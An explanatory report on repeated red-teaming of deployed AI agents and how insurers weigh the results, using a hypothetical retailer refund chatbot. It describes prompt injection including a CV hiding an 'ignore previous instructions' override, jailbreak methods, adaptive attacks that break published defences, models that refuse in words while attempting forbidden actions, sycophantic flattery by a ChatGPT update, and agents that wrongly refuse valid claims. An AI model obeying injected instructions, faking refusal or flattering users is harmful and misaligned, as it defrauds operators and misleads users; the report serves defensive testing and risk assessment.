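# Recurring Adversarial Testing of Deployed AI Systems and Its Use by Insurers

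## Recurring adversarial testing and the people who rely on it

Recurring adversarial testing means trying to make a working AI system fail, both on a schedule and after important changes to the system. Companies do it to find weaknesses before a fraudster does, and they repeat it because models, attacks and systems keep changing. A testing round is one complete cycle, in which testers decide what to attack, attack it, grade and report what happened, and test again after repairs. Insurers have begun to take an interest in the results because they may have to pay when such a system goes wrong.

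A hypothetical retailer uses a chatbot as its refund agent. The chatbot runs on a language model that the retailer buys from an AI company. It handles 200,000 conversations a month, reads order records and can issue refunds of up to $200.

Most ways of misusing the agent need no technical skill. A customer who received a parcel can say it never arrived. Somebody who has found a stranger's order number can ask the agent to confirm the delivery address. The $200 cap limits the size of each theft but not how many there are. If one conversation in a thousand ended in a wrongful $200 refund, the retailer would lose $40,000 a month.

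So the retailer has legal as well as financial reasons to want to know how the agent behaves under attack. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot made up, a case that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists among the common failures of AI agents. Customers care because order records contain home addresses, and because an agent with overly strict rules will turn honest people away. An insurer thinking of covering the retailer has to judge how often and how badly the agent will fail. Deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions, is called underwriting.

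### Why testing the model is not enough

The retailer could ask the AI company for its safety results, but those describe only the model. The retailer's customers use a deployed system, which combines the model with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and safeguards. In the refund agent, these include the written returns policy, the link to the order database, the payment tool and the $200 cap.

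The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops a private standard for AI agents, made this point in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* adds memory, login credentials, human approval points and monitoring to the list of parts, and concludes that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether the whole system is under control. AIUC discloses in the same document that it has a commercial interest in selling assessments of the whole system, but research from outside the company points to the same conclusion.

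*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without working tools in a simulated financial-transaction setting, keeping the prompts and policies the same. Adding the tools changed how safely the models behaved. The study covers one domain and one simulation, but it usefully separates what a model says, what it attempts and what takes effect. Suppose the refund agent keeps trying to pay out $900 and the payment software keeps rejecting it. The retailer's accounts would show no loss, but a single change to the software could let the payment through.

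A written refusal can mislead in the same way. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 219 cases in which a model refused in its written reply but attempted the forbidden action anyway, even under instructions that stressed safety. Changing the operator's standing instructions could shift the same model's measured safety by up to 57 percentage points. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) accordingly treats safety as a property of a model working through particular control software in a particular environment.

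Model tests still help a buyer choose between models. But a weak model with a firm payment limit may cost the retailer less than a strong model with no limit, and only a test of the deployed system would show that.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its operator's wishes. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. If a candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, the model may do so.

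It may obey because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks the recruiter's words as instructions and the CV as material to assess. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by making the software keep commands and data separate. David C thinks the weakness in language models may never be fully fixed. He advises planning for the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. With the refund agent, an attacker could read every order record it can reach and issue $200 refunds repeatedly. If the retailer restricts the agent to the logged-in customer's orders, the worst case becomes much less severe without any change to the model.

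A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes users who got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to drop its shopping role. In spring 2026, social media posts claimed a similarly harmless jailbreak, in which people got McDonald's ordering assistant to write computer code. The article cites a source who said an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fake.

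Usage varies, and Fast Company itself calls this trick prompt injection. The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is useful because a jailbreak comes from the person typing, while an injected instruction can arrive in a document during an honest customer's conversation, and that customer may be the victim.

A jailbreak can also be a plausible lie. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built an automated attacker that reads a company's rules, looks for an exception and invents a story to fit it. To cancel a non-refundable flight, for example, it might claim that the airline had cancelled first and leave out the ticket type. This worked in 70% of attempts against an airline service agent, compared with 35% for a well-known general-purpose jailbreak text and 42.5% for a simulated customer who asked for forbidden things with no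 strategy. The experiment used 20 airline scenarios with four runs each, on models that are now old, so the percentages are out of date. The ordering still suggests that testing a refund agent only with well-known jailbreaks can miss more effective attacks.

### Different ways of examining the agent

Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, is one of several ways to find out how a system behaves. People confuse these methods, and sellers sometimes describe one as another.

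| Method | What people do | What it would reveal about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a standard set of tasks that others also use | How the bought-in model compares with its rivals at following rules |
| Performance evaluation | Send realistic, honest requests | How often the agent pays the right amount, and how often it refuses a valid claim |
| Adversarial testing | Lie, insist and plant instructions to force a failure | Whether a determined person can get a forbidden refund or someone else's address, and how bad the damage could be |
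| Runtime monitoring | Watch real conversations and payments for signs of attack or failure | Whether something is going wrong now, such as a sudden run of refunds to new gift cards |
| Organisational audit | Inspect records, duties and controls | Who may raise the $200 cap, and whether anyone repaired the faults from the last round |

An AI system can perform very differently under honest and hostile conditions. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a retailer with a customer service agent, a written policy and 33 tools, then tested the agent with matched pairs of customers, one honest and one manipulative. In one pair, the honest customer asks for a refund on a gift card already linked to the account. The manipulative customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval the policy requires, and changes tactics whenever the agent resists.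 Manipulative customers never see the policy.

Six models released in 2025 and 2026 played the agent and failed between 28% and 48% of the basic attack tasks. An agent fails if it gives in to the manipulation, but it can also fail by refusing a legitimate request. Once the simulated customer has finished its manipulation attempts, it asks for something the policy allows, where such an option exists, and an agent that refuses fails the task. This rule matters to a retailer because an agent that refused every request would never pay a fraudster but would be useless.

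An attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produce a defined failure. It means little without the number of attempts and the kind of attacker. In *TACT-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 failed about 12% of the time against a simulated customer who improvised, and 28% on the same tasks against one with a prepared story and a series of fallback tactics, so two retailers running the same agent could report very different rates. The average failure rate across the six models rose from 39% to 56% when the attacker first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation.

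Benchmarks, including this one, still measure performance in a setting other than the retailer's own. Trout and colleagues consider them useful for comparison but too imprecise for pricing a specific deployment. They also describe chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. At the retailer, that could mean feeding the agent corrupted order records.

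Monitoring catches problems that testers did not think of. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models can detect an evaluation. They use "monitoring" for any measurement after launch, including repeat tests, which is broader than the sense in the table. Monitoring can also give early warning of an attack. Attackers usually have to refine a trick before it works, so David C recommends looking for failed tool calls. But monitoring alone lets attackers act first, with real money and customer records at stake.

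An audit answers a different question from an adversarial test. An auditor may find an approval process that looks sensible on paper but that testers can persuade the agent to bypass within minutes. Testers may find the weakness without knowing why nobody fixed it after the last round. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize current practice for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the people and processes around them. They would extend red teaming to a system's whole life, from first idea to retirement, which is more than most companies have in mind when they order a test.

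A problem found by any method is a vulnerability, a near miss or an incident, depending on how far it has gone. A vulnerability is a weakness that could cause harm, such as the agent sending refunds to any email address a customer supplies. If someone tries to use that weakness to steal $180 and the payment software blocks the transfer because the address is not on file, the retailer has had a near miss. If the theft succeeds, it is an incident.

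### The parties

The model provider trains and sells the underlying language model. The system developer, which may be an outside software firm or the retailer's own engineers, builds the refund agent around that model. The retailer is the deploying company because it puts the agent in front of customers. An independent tester, who did not build the agent, attacks it, and an auditor checks the controls and the records.

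On the insurance side, a broker helps the retailer find cover and presents its case to insurers. The insurer carries the risk and pays valid claims. Sometimes the retailer deals with a managing general agent, a specialist firm that underwrites and issues policies on behalf of insurers. A reinsurer insures the insurer. Reinsurers worry especially about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the market for business access to such models, so a fault in one model could affect many refund agents in the same week.

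ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had insurance for them, based on a certificate under AIUC's standard. The agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. Under AIUC's model, accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The announcement is the company's account of its own product and does not include the number of failures.

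Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer's opinion of a test should count for more than the tester's, because testers and auditors lose little when they are wrong, whereas an insurer pays. The argument is reasonable, but its lead author works for AIUC. It also depends on insurers being able to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

### The terms of a policy

The premium is the price the retailer pays for cover, usually stated per year. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, often with a lower limit for each claim. An exclusion is a type of loss that the policy expressly leaves out, and some insurers now write exclusions for AI. The deductible is the part of a loss that the retailer pays before the cover applies. A single $200 theft would hardly ever exceed the deductible, but thousands of thefts or a leak of order records might.

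Insurance can cover the retailer's own losses, such as the stolen refunds, or its liability when a customer sues over a leaked address. The insurer tracks the performance of its business using the loss ratio, which is claims and related costs divided by premiums earned. When the policy period ends, usually after a year, the insurer and the retailer either agree on terms for renewal or let the policy lapse.

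## Why a single assessment goes out of date

An insurance policy usually lasts a year, while an adversarial test of the refund agent might take a week. If the testers finish in January and the agent holds up well, the insurer may still be relying on their report in December. The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. A test result applies to one configuration of the system, one set of attacks and one pattern of use.
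2. The system, the attacks and the use all change after the test.
3. Some of those changes make a failure more likely or more expensive.
4. The operator often cannot tell which changes matter without testing again.

Few people would dispute that a test result applies only to the system the testers attacked. The rest of the argument that a single assessment goes out of date depends on factual claims, some much better supported than others.

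### Which system a result belongs to

With conventional software, it is easy to check whether an old result still applies. A security audit names a version of the program, often with a hash, a short code computed from the program's file that changes if the file does. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name of a hosted AI model gives no such assurance, because it only directs a request to a service. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions, the safety filters or the hardware behind that name without telling anyone.

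Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can later recover the system it was about. An unbound claim may still be true, but an auditor cannot check whether it applies to the system now running. The auditor can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every conversation as possibly involving an uncertified system. Both options are burdensome. Their example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which reportedly generated sexualised images of minors in late 2025. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

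### Changes to the system

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the updated model was flattering users, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The company had tested the update before launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update despite the testers' doubts. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.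 OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it.

The episode shows how quickly a product's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. An assessment of ChatGPT from the week before would have covered a version that users no longer had. But repeating OpenAI's tests would not have revealed the problem, because OpenAI had already run them on the new version and the results were reassuring. Recurring testing would have helped only if somebody had added a test for a kind of failure that the old ones did not cover.

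Unlike a ChatGPT user, a retailer that buys a model for its own product can often choose a dated version that the provider promises to keep the same. People have questioned whether such versions really stay the same since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared ChatGPT's answers over time. Their comparison is weak evidence about unannounced changes, because they tested versions that were openly different.

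Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests for a particular model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first pieces of its reply. Because these probabilities vary from one request to the next, the researchers flagged a change only when the values moved far outside their usual range.

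They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 7% chance of changing in any given month and a 58% chance over a year. Rates varied widely between providers. The hosting company Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Almost all the suspected changes affected models that many companies host and whose weights are free to download. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply.

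Most endpoints do not reveal these probabilities, so much the same team developed a method that needs only the text of a reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. A tiny change to the model then makes one word much more likely, and the other stops appearing. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. In one case, the host, Together AI, had announced in its public log that it was sending requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different and larger one.

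OpenAI's dated versions look less stable by another measure. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of the codes that OpenAI attached to replies from six model names, four of them dated. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that handled the request. The researchers kept the prompt, settings and account the same, yet the replies under each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's replies.

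A new code does not prove that the model behaved differently. In their 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the endpoint for one of the four dated names, GPT-4o's August 2024 version. The two periods do not overlap, but the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI constantly changes the systems that run a dated model while its answers stay much the same. Such changes do more to weaken an auditor's paper trail than to weaken the case for trusting last month's results.

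Systems can also change by accident. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Operators change their own systems too. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

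New tools and instructions can greatly change what an AI system can do, even when the model stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a case in which researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and surrounding software of one leading model. Its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The tasks measured ability rather than safety, but an agent that uses its tools better can also do more damage when somebody misdirects it.

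The argument that changes to data sources and permissions can make an assessment outdated rests more on reasoning than on published incidents. Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent read photographs and notes that customers upload. Outsiders can now plant instructions in those uploads, an attack that testers could not have tried in January. Or suppose the retailer raises the refund cap from $200 to $500. The attack success rate might stay the same, but each successful theft could cost two and a half times as much.

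### Whether updates make a system safer

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a common assumption among buyers, that newer models are safer, by trying the same 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. An automated attacker used two methods on each request. One repeatedly revised the wording in response to the model's replies, and the other rewrote the request once to make it persuasive. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, considered the reply harmful.

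| Model, oldest first | Both methods together | Single persuasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 3.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 7.63% |

The share of successful attacks halved with one release and tripled with the next, which was only a point update. The weak spots also changed. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with technical requests, such as developing software exploits, and attacks on Fable 5.1 with requests about psychological manipulation and white-collar crime.

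The comparison is flawed, as Franco discloses, because the tests of Fable 5.1 took place some months later and used a newer attacking model, which may account for some of the increase. But fraudsters can switch to newer models too, so a company still relying on the 2.72% figure would have been wrong about its exposure whatever caused the increase.

Other evidence is more favourable to updates. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 existing jailbreak methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that newer models generally resisted them better. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its testers found none in Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the versions before them. Testers using expert guidance found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and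 none in Grok 4.5, but the newer version had as many as before, or more, in the four other subject areas.

So an update may well reduce the risk, and an old test may be too pessimistic. But an operator cannot safely tell from the version number whether the risk rose or fell, or assume that an overall improvement extends to the particular failure it cares about, such as refund fraud, which none of these studies measured.

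### Changes in attack methods

Even if a system never changes, it could become easier to break as attackers learn. The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tried to break 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had tested with fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

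Nasr and colleagues tested defences against attackers who could adapt. Their automated attacks generate an input, score the system's response, then keep and revise the inputs that work. They chose a suitable version of this loop for each defence and ran it with plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
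|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also screens text with a detector | 71% |
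| MELON | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that happen anyway | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

On a selected subset of the tests, the human competitors together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These percentages don't predict how the refund agent would perform. Attackers could see how confident some of the detectors were, which a customer typing into a chat window cannot, and each defence was used alone rather than as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. More fundamentally, the experiment is mainly evidence against weak testing rather than for monthly tests, because the defences had not got any worse since their inventors first tested them. A determined attacker could probably have broken them on the first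 day.

A safeguard from Anthropic shows how a strong test result can go out of date. In more than 3,700 hours of attacks by human testers, only one attack had completely succeeded. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described a fully automated attack that got past the safeguard. The earlier testing was about as thorough as such testing gets, but it could not cover a method that nobody had yet developed. The new attack took months of expert work to develop, so few fraudsters would have had it at the time.

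The best safeguards have become harder to break overall. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological requests on the first, and more than seven hours on the second. Yet the institute's testers eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says its search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

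Lists of attacks go out of date as well. Franco also tried well-known tricks, such as encoding a request or asking the model to play a role, nearly 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The attacker that revised its wording as it went succeeded with 8.52% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. A retailer that reran only the well-known tricks every month would learn almost nothing about its current attackers.

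### Changes in use

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. An overly agreeable model is a nuisance to someone working on a spreadsheet, but it can harm someone deciding whether to leave a marriage. A change in how people use a product can therefore make an existing weakness more serious even if the model stays the same.

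The refund agent might face less dramatic changes. For example, the retailer might start selling in Portugal while the filter that screens conversations for abuse works well only in English. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. A January test in English would not reveal this problem.

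Losses also depend on volume. If the number of conversations doubled to 400,000 in December, a failure rate of one wrongful $200 refund per thousand conversations would cost the retailer $80,000 that month instead of $40,000. The retailer can calculate this by applying the old failure rate to the new volume, without another adversarial test, provided that holiday customers and fraudsters behave like those in January.

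Nobody seems to know how fast use changes in general. Trout and colleagues estimate a timescale of roughly four months for new uses and vulnerabilities, by analogy with the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete. They cite measurements only for task length, so their estimate for uses and vulnerabilities is best treated as an informed guess.

### Working out which changes matter

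The retailer knows without retesting when it has edited its instructions or raised its cap, and it can often reason about the consequences. A new colour for the chat window, for example, needs no adversarial test. AIUC generally prefers a limited reassessment to a full one when the operator can show which parts of the system a change leaves unaffected. This is sensible, although the GPT-4o update is a warning that changes which look harmless individually can interact.

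The retailer can read release notes to learn about changes the provider makes. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. The retailer can also automatically check for changes. Hourly checks using the method from Chauvin and colleagues would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year on the mostly inexpensive models they monitored. They found suitable prompts for only 78% of 131 endpoints, and the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning.

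An alarm of this kind can save money. If it does not go off for six months, the retailer has some reason to think that the underlying model has not changed and that its old test results still apply to that part of the system. If it does go off, the retailer learns only that the outputs have changed. The cause might be a new graphics card or a model that now gives gift cards to anyone who claims hardship, and the retailer has to attack the agent again to find out which. The alarm also cannot detect new attacks, because they do not change the model's ordinary answers.

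Operators are therefore best able to judge a change without testing when they made the change themselves. They are much less able to judge a provider's updates this way, and they can hardly judge new attacks at all. The retailer can find out whether a new attack works on its agent only by trying it or by waiting for a real fraudster to do so.

### When one assessment is enough

Some systems change very little. The retailer might replace the refund agent with an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours. This assistant would run a downloaded model on the retailer's own servers, read a fixed page of text and have no tools. The retailer could use a hash to confirm that nobody had altered the model file. Somebody might still find a new way to make the assistant say something rude, but it could not pay anyone or reveal an address. A thorough test before launch could remain a reasonable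 basis for decisions for a long time.

A thorough test can also be worth more than frequent shallow ones. In an experiment by Nasr and colleagues, human competitors found attacks that automated search missed. In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks with expert guidance as with random search. A retailer that splits a fixed budget into twelve cheap automated rounds could learn less in a year than one that hires skilled testers for two weeks. This is a strong objection to replacing deep tests with shallow ones, because the January exercise by experts may reveal flaws that no later routine round would detect. But a cheap check after a change can still help keep the experts' findings current.

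Protections that do not depend on the model's judgement go out of date more slowly. The $200 limit in the payment software applies no matter how persuasive the customer is. The limit needs retesting when somebody changes that software, but not each time a new jailbreak circulates. The retailer should still check whether an attacker can get around the limit with several smaller refunds.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues set out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies the same principle to hidden instructions. One model turns the user's request into a plan before it sees any outside content. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks the actions against fixed rules. Instructions hidden in a document cannot add a step to the plan, however they are worded. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, most of which relied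 on a model's ability to resist or recognise malicious text.

CaMeL would only partly protect the refund agent. It treats the user as trustworthy and outside content as suspect, but the retailer's main worry is the user, who is the customer. A customer who falsely reports a missing parcel has injected nothing, and the resulting plan will be to pay a refund. The retailer would still have to test how well the agent checks such claims.

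Finally, bad results tend to stay useful for longer than good ones. A clean result in January doesn't rule out a new attack succeeding in June, but a successful attack reveals a weakness that may remain after an update. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated search for jailbreaks, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation, though it did not measure how often. If the January testers got a stranger's address out of the refund agent, the retailer should assume that the same attack still works in December unless a retest has shown otherwise.

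## How often to test, and which changes should trigger a test

To choose how often to test its refund agent, the retailer has to decide how much it is worth paying to find weaknesses sooner. Suppose a new way of cheating the agent starts to work on 10 March. Fraudsters have about three weeks before the next test if the retailer tests on the first of every month, and almost ten months if it tests every New Year's Day. They have longer if the test misses the weakness.

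### How long a vulnerability goes unnoticed

Let *T* be the number of months between tests, and *d* the probability that a test finds a particular vulnerability if it is there. Assume that the vulnerability appears at a random moment, and that every test has the same chance of finding it, whatever happened in earlier tests.

1. The next test comes, on average, *T*/2 months after the vulnerability appears.
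2. Testers need 1/*d* tests on average to find it. If *d* is 0.5, they need two.
3. The first of these tests comes after *T*/2 months, and each of the other 1/*d* − 1 tests adds another *T* months.

The mean time to discovery is therefore *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1), which simplifies to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

| Interval | Mean time to discovery if *d* = 0.5 | Mean time to discovery if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
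| Monthly | 1.5 months | 0.6 months |
| Quarterly | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| Yearly | 18 months | 7.3 months |

Some vulnerabilities last much longer than the average. With yearly tests and *d* = 0.5, one in eight goes undetected in three tests in a row and so survives for more than two years.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that testers are equally likely to find every vulnerability. Suppose monthly testers have a 0.9 chance of finding each obvious vulnerability and a 0.1 chance of finding each subtle one, and that half of all vulnerabilities are subtle. The average chance is still 0.5, but the mean time to discovery is about 5 months instead of 1.5, because the subtle ones take 9.5 months on average. A regression suite, which is a fixed set of past attacks that testers rerun in every round, is an extreme case of unequal chances because it tends to catch a weakness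 the first time or never. Running it more often therefore adds little unless the system has changed.

The retailer can estimate *d* by planting known faults in a copy of the agent, such as a missing check on who placed an order, and counting how many the testers find without hints. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, so the estimate will tend to be too high. But the formula overstates the delay when fraud monitoring or a customer complaint reveals a weakness between tests, as may happen.

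### Repair time and weak tests

Fraudsters can use a vulnerability until somebody fixes it, so the period of exposure includes the repair time as well as the time to discovery. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, recommends deadlines for fixing a weakness or reducing its impact. The deadlines in its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) range from 12 hours to 192 days, depending on the type of certification, the possible damage and how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the weakness.

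If the retailer's engineers take three months to make each repair, moving from quarterly to monthly tests with *d* = 0.9 cuts mean exposure only from 4.8 months to 3.6. If they take a week, the same change cuts it from about 2.1 months to 0.9. A retailer with a long repair queue should probably spend money on shortening it before paying for more tests.

The retailer can also use the formula to compare thorough tests with frequent shallow ones. A monthly test with a 10% chance of finding a given vulnerability takes 9.5 months on average to find it, while a quarterly test with a 90% chance takes 1.8 months. The monthly test would need a chance of at least 43% to match the quarterly one, and 13% to match even a yearly test with a 90% chance.

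The retailer cannot tell from a clean report which kind of test it has bought. A penetration test is a largely manual attempt to break into a system as a real attacker would. Guidance in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a set of rules for businesses that handle card payments, treats a penetration test that finds nothing as a typical sign of a poor tester. That may be too harsh for a simple assistant with no tools, but a retailer whose refund agent passes every monthly test should at least find out how hard the testers tried.

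### Changes that should not wait for the schedule

Many vulnerabilities appear when somebody changes the system, not at random as the formula assumes. If the retailer tests the agent whenever it is changed, it catches a share *d* of the new vulnerabilities at once, and only the rest wait for scheduled tests. With yearly tests and *d* = 0.9, the mean time to discovery for these vulnerabilities falls from 7.3 months to 0.7 months. If the retailer tests before release, it can fix the faults it finds before they reach a customer.

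A material change is one large enough to require new testing. AIUC recommended defining the term in its response to the Financial Stability Board and offered a list of triggers. The table condenses that list and applies it to the refund agent.

| What changes | Example at the retailer | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, provider or safety settings | The provider retires the dated version that the agent uses | The whole regression suite, new attacks and honest requests |
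| Instructions, policies, reference material or safeguards | The returns period goes from 30 days to 60 | Lies about the purchase date, and honest claims near the limit |
| Data sources or their sensitivity | The agent starts reading customers' photographs | Instructions hidden in photographs |
| Tools and connected systems | The agent gets a new payment tool | Forbidden payments, and use of the wrong tool |
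| Permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | The cap rises from $200 to $500 | Refunds above the cap, whole or in parts |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation to other agents | The agent remembers earlier conversations | A false claim made in one conversation and used in the next |
| Monitoring, recovery or human oversight | Staff stop reviewing refunds overnight | A burst of thefts at 3 a.m., to see who notices |
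| Hosting, suppliers or other outside services | The retailer changes its payment processor | Payments that fail halfway or go out twice |
| Scale, country, customers or purpose | The retailer opens in Portugal | Attacks in Portuguese |
| Threats, incidents, near misses or falling performance | A new jailbreak circulates online | That jailbreak and variations on it |

The retailer can use the list to see where to look, but the list doesn't set how big a change must be to trigger a test. Almost any edit falls into one of the ten rows, and a retailer that ran a full test after every corrected typo would soon give up either the tests or the small corrections. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) deals with a similar problem by sorting significant changes to cloud services into routine recurring, adaptive and transformative changes, each with its own rules. A move to a different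 class of certification needs a new assessment.

The retailer could use a simpler version. It would run the regression suite after a small edit to the agent's instructions, add targeted attacks after a new tool or permission, and commission a full test when the model or the agent's job changes. The person whose release is waiting has a reason to call a change small, so somebody else should decide how big it is.

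### Example: a new payment tool

Suppose the agent can refund only the card that the customer paid with. Some customers' cards have expired, so the retailer adds a tool that sends refunds to a different card, whose number the customer types into the chat. A thief who claims a refund on a stranger's order can now ask the agent to send the money to the thief's own card, whereas before it would have gone to the stranger.

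AIUC recommends mapping each change to the risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals it affects. It also sketches a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The retailer would keep the settings and logs that show its controls exist, and an independent tester would attempt unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's intended scope. For the refund agent, the retailer could work through the change like this:

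1. **Record what changed.** The agent now chooses between two payment tools, can send money to a new destination and sees card numbers.
2. **List the harms.** A thief could redirect a stranger's refund. The agent could pay the same claim once through each tool. The $200 cap might apply to each tool separately, which would allow $400. Card numbers could remain in the chat logs.
3. **Write a test for each harm.** Testers pose as the owner of somebody else's order, ask for a second refund after receiving the first, try to exceed the cap by using both tools, and search the logs for the dummy card numbers they typed.
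4. **Choose the old tests to repeat.** The model reads a description of the new tool in every conversation, which could affect its other decisions, so the retailer reruns the whole regression suite. It can leave out tests of the website's login page if it can show that nothing there has changed.
5. **Decide whether to release it.** The retailer originally approved an agent that could return money only to the card that paid. AIUC would have the retailer reconsider that approval before expanding the agent's use, and it leaves the decision to the deploying company, not to the tester or the supplier of the tool.

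The payment-card rules also apply, because the agent sees card numbers. Under the PCI Council's standard, a business must evaluate whether a change in the flow or storage of card data is significant. If it is, the retailer needs new penetration tests and scans. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the retailer must also reconfirm which systems the rules cover and update its diagrams of where card data goes. A separate payment page run by a specialist company might spare the retailer much of this work, because the agent would never see the card number.

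### Intervals in existing schemes

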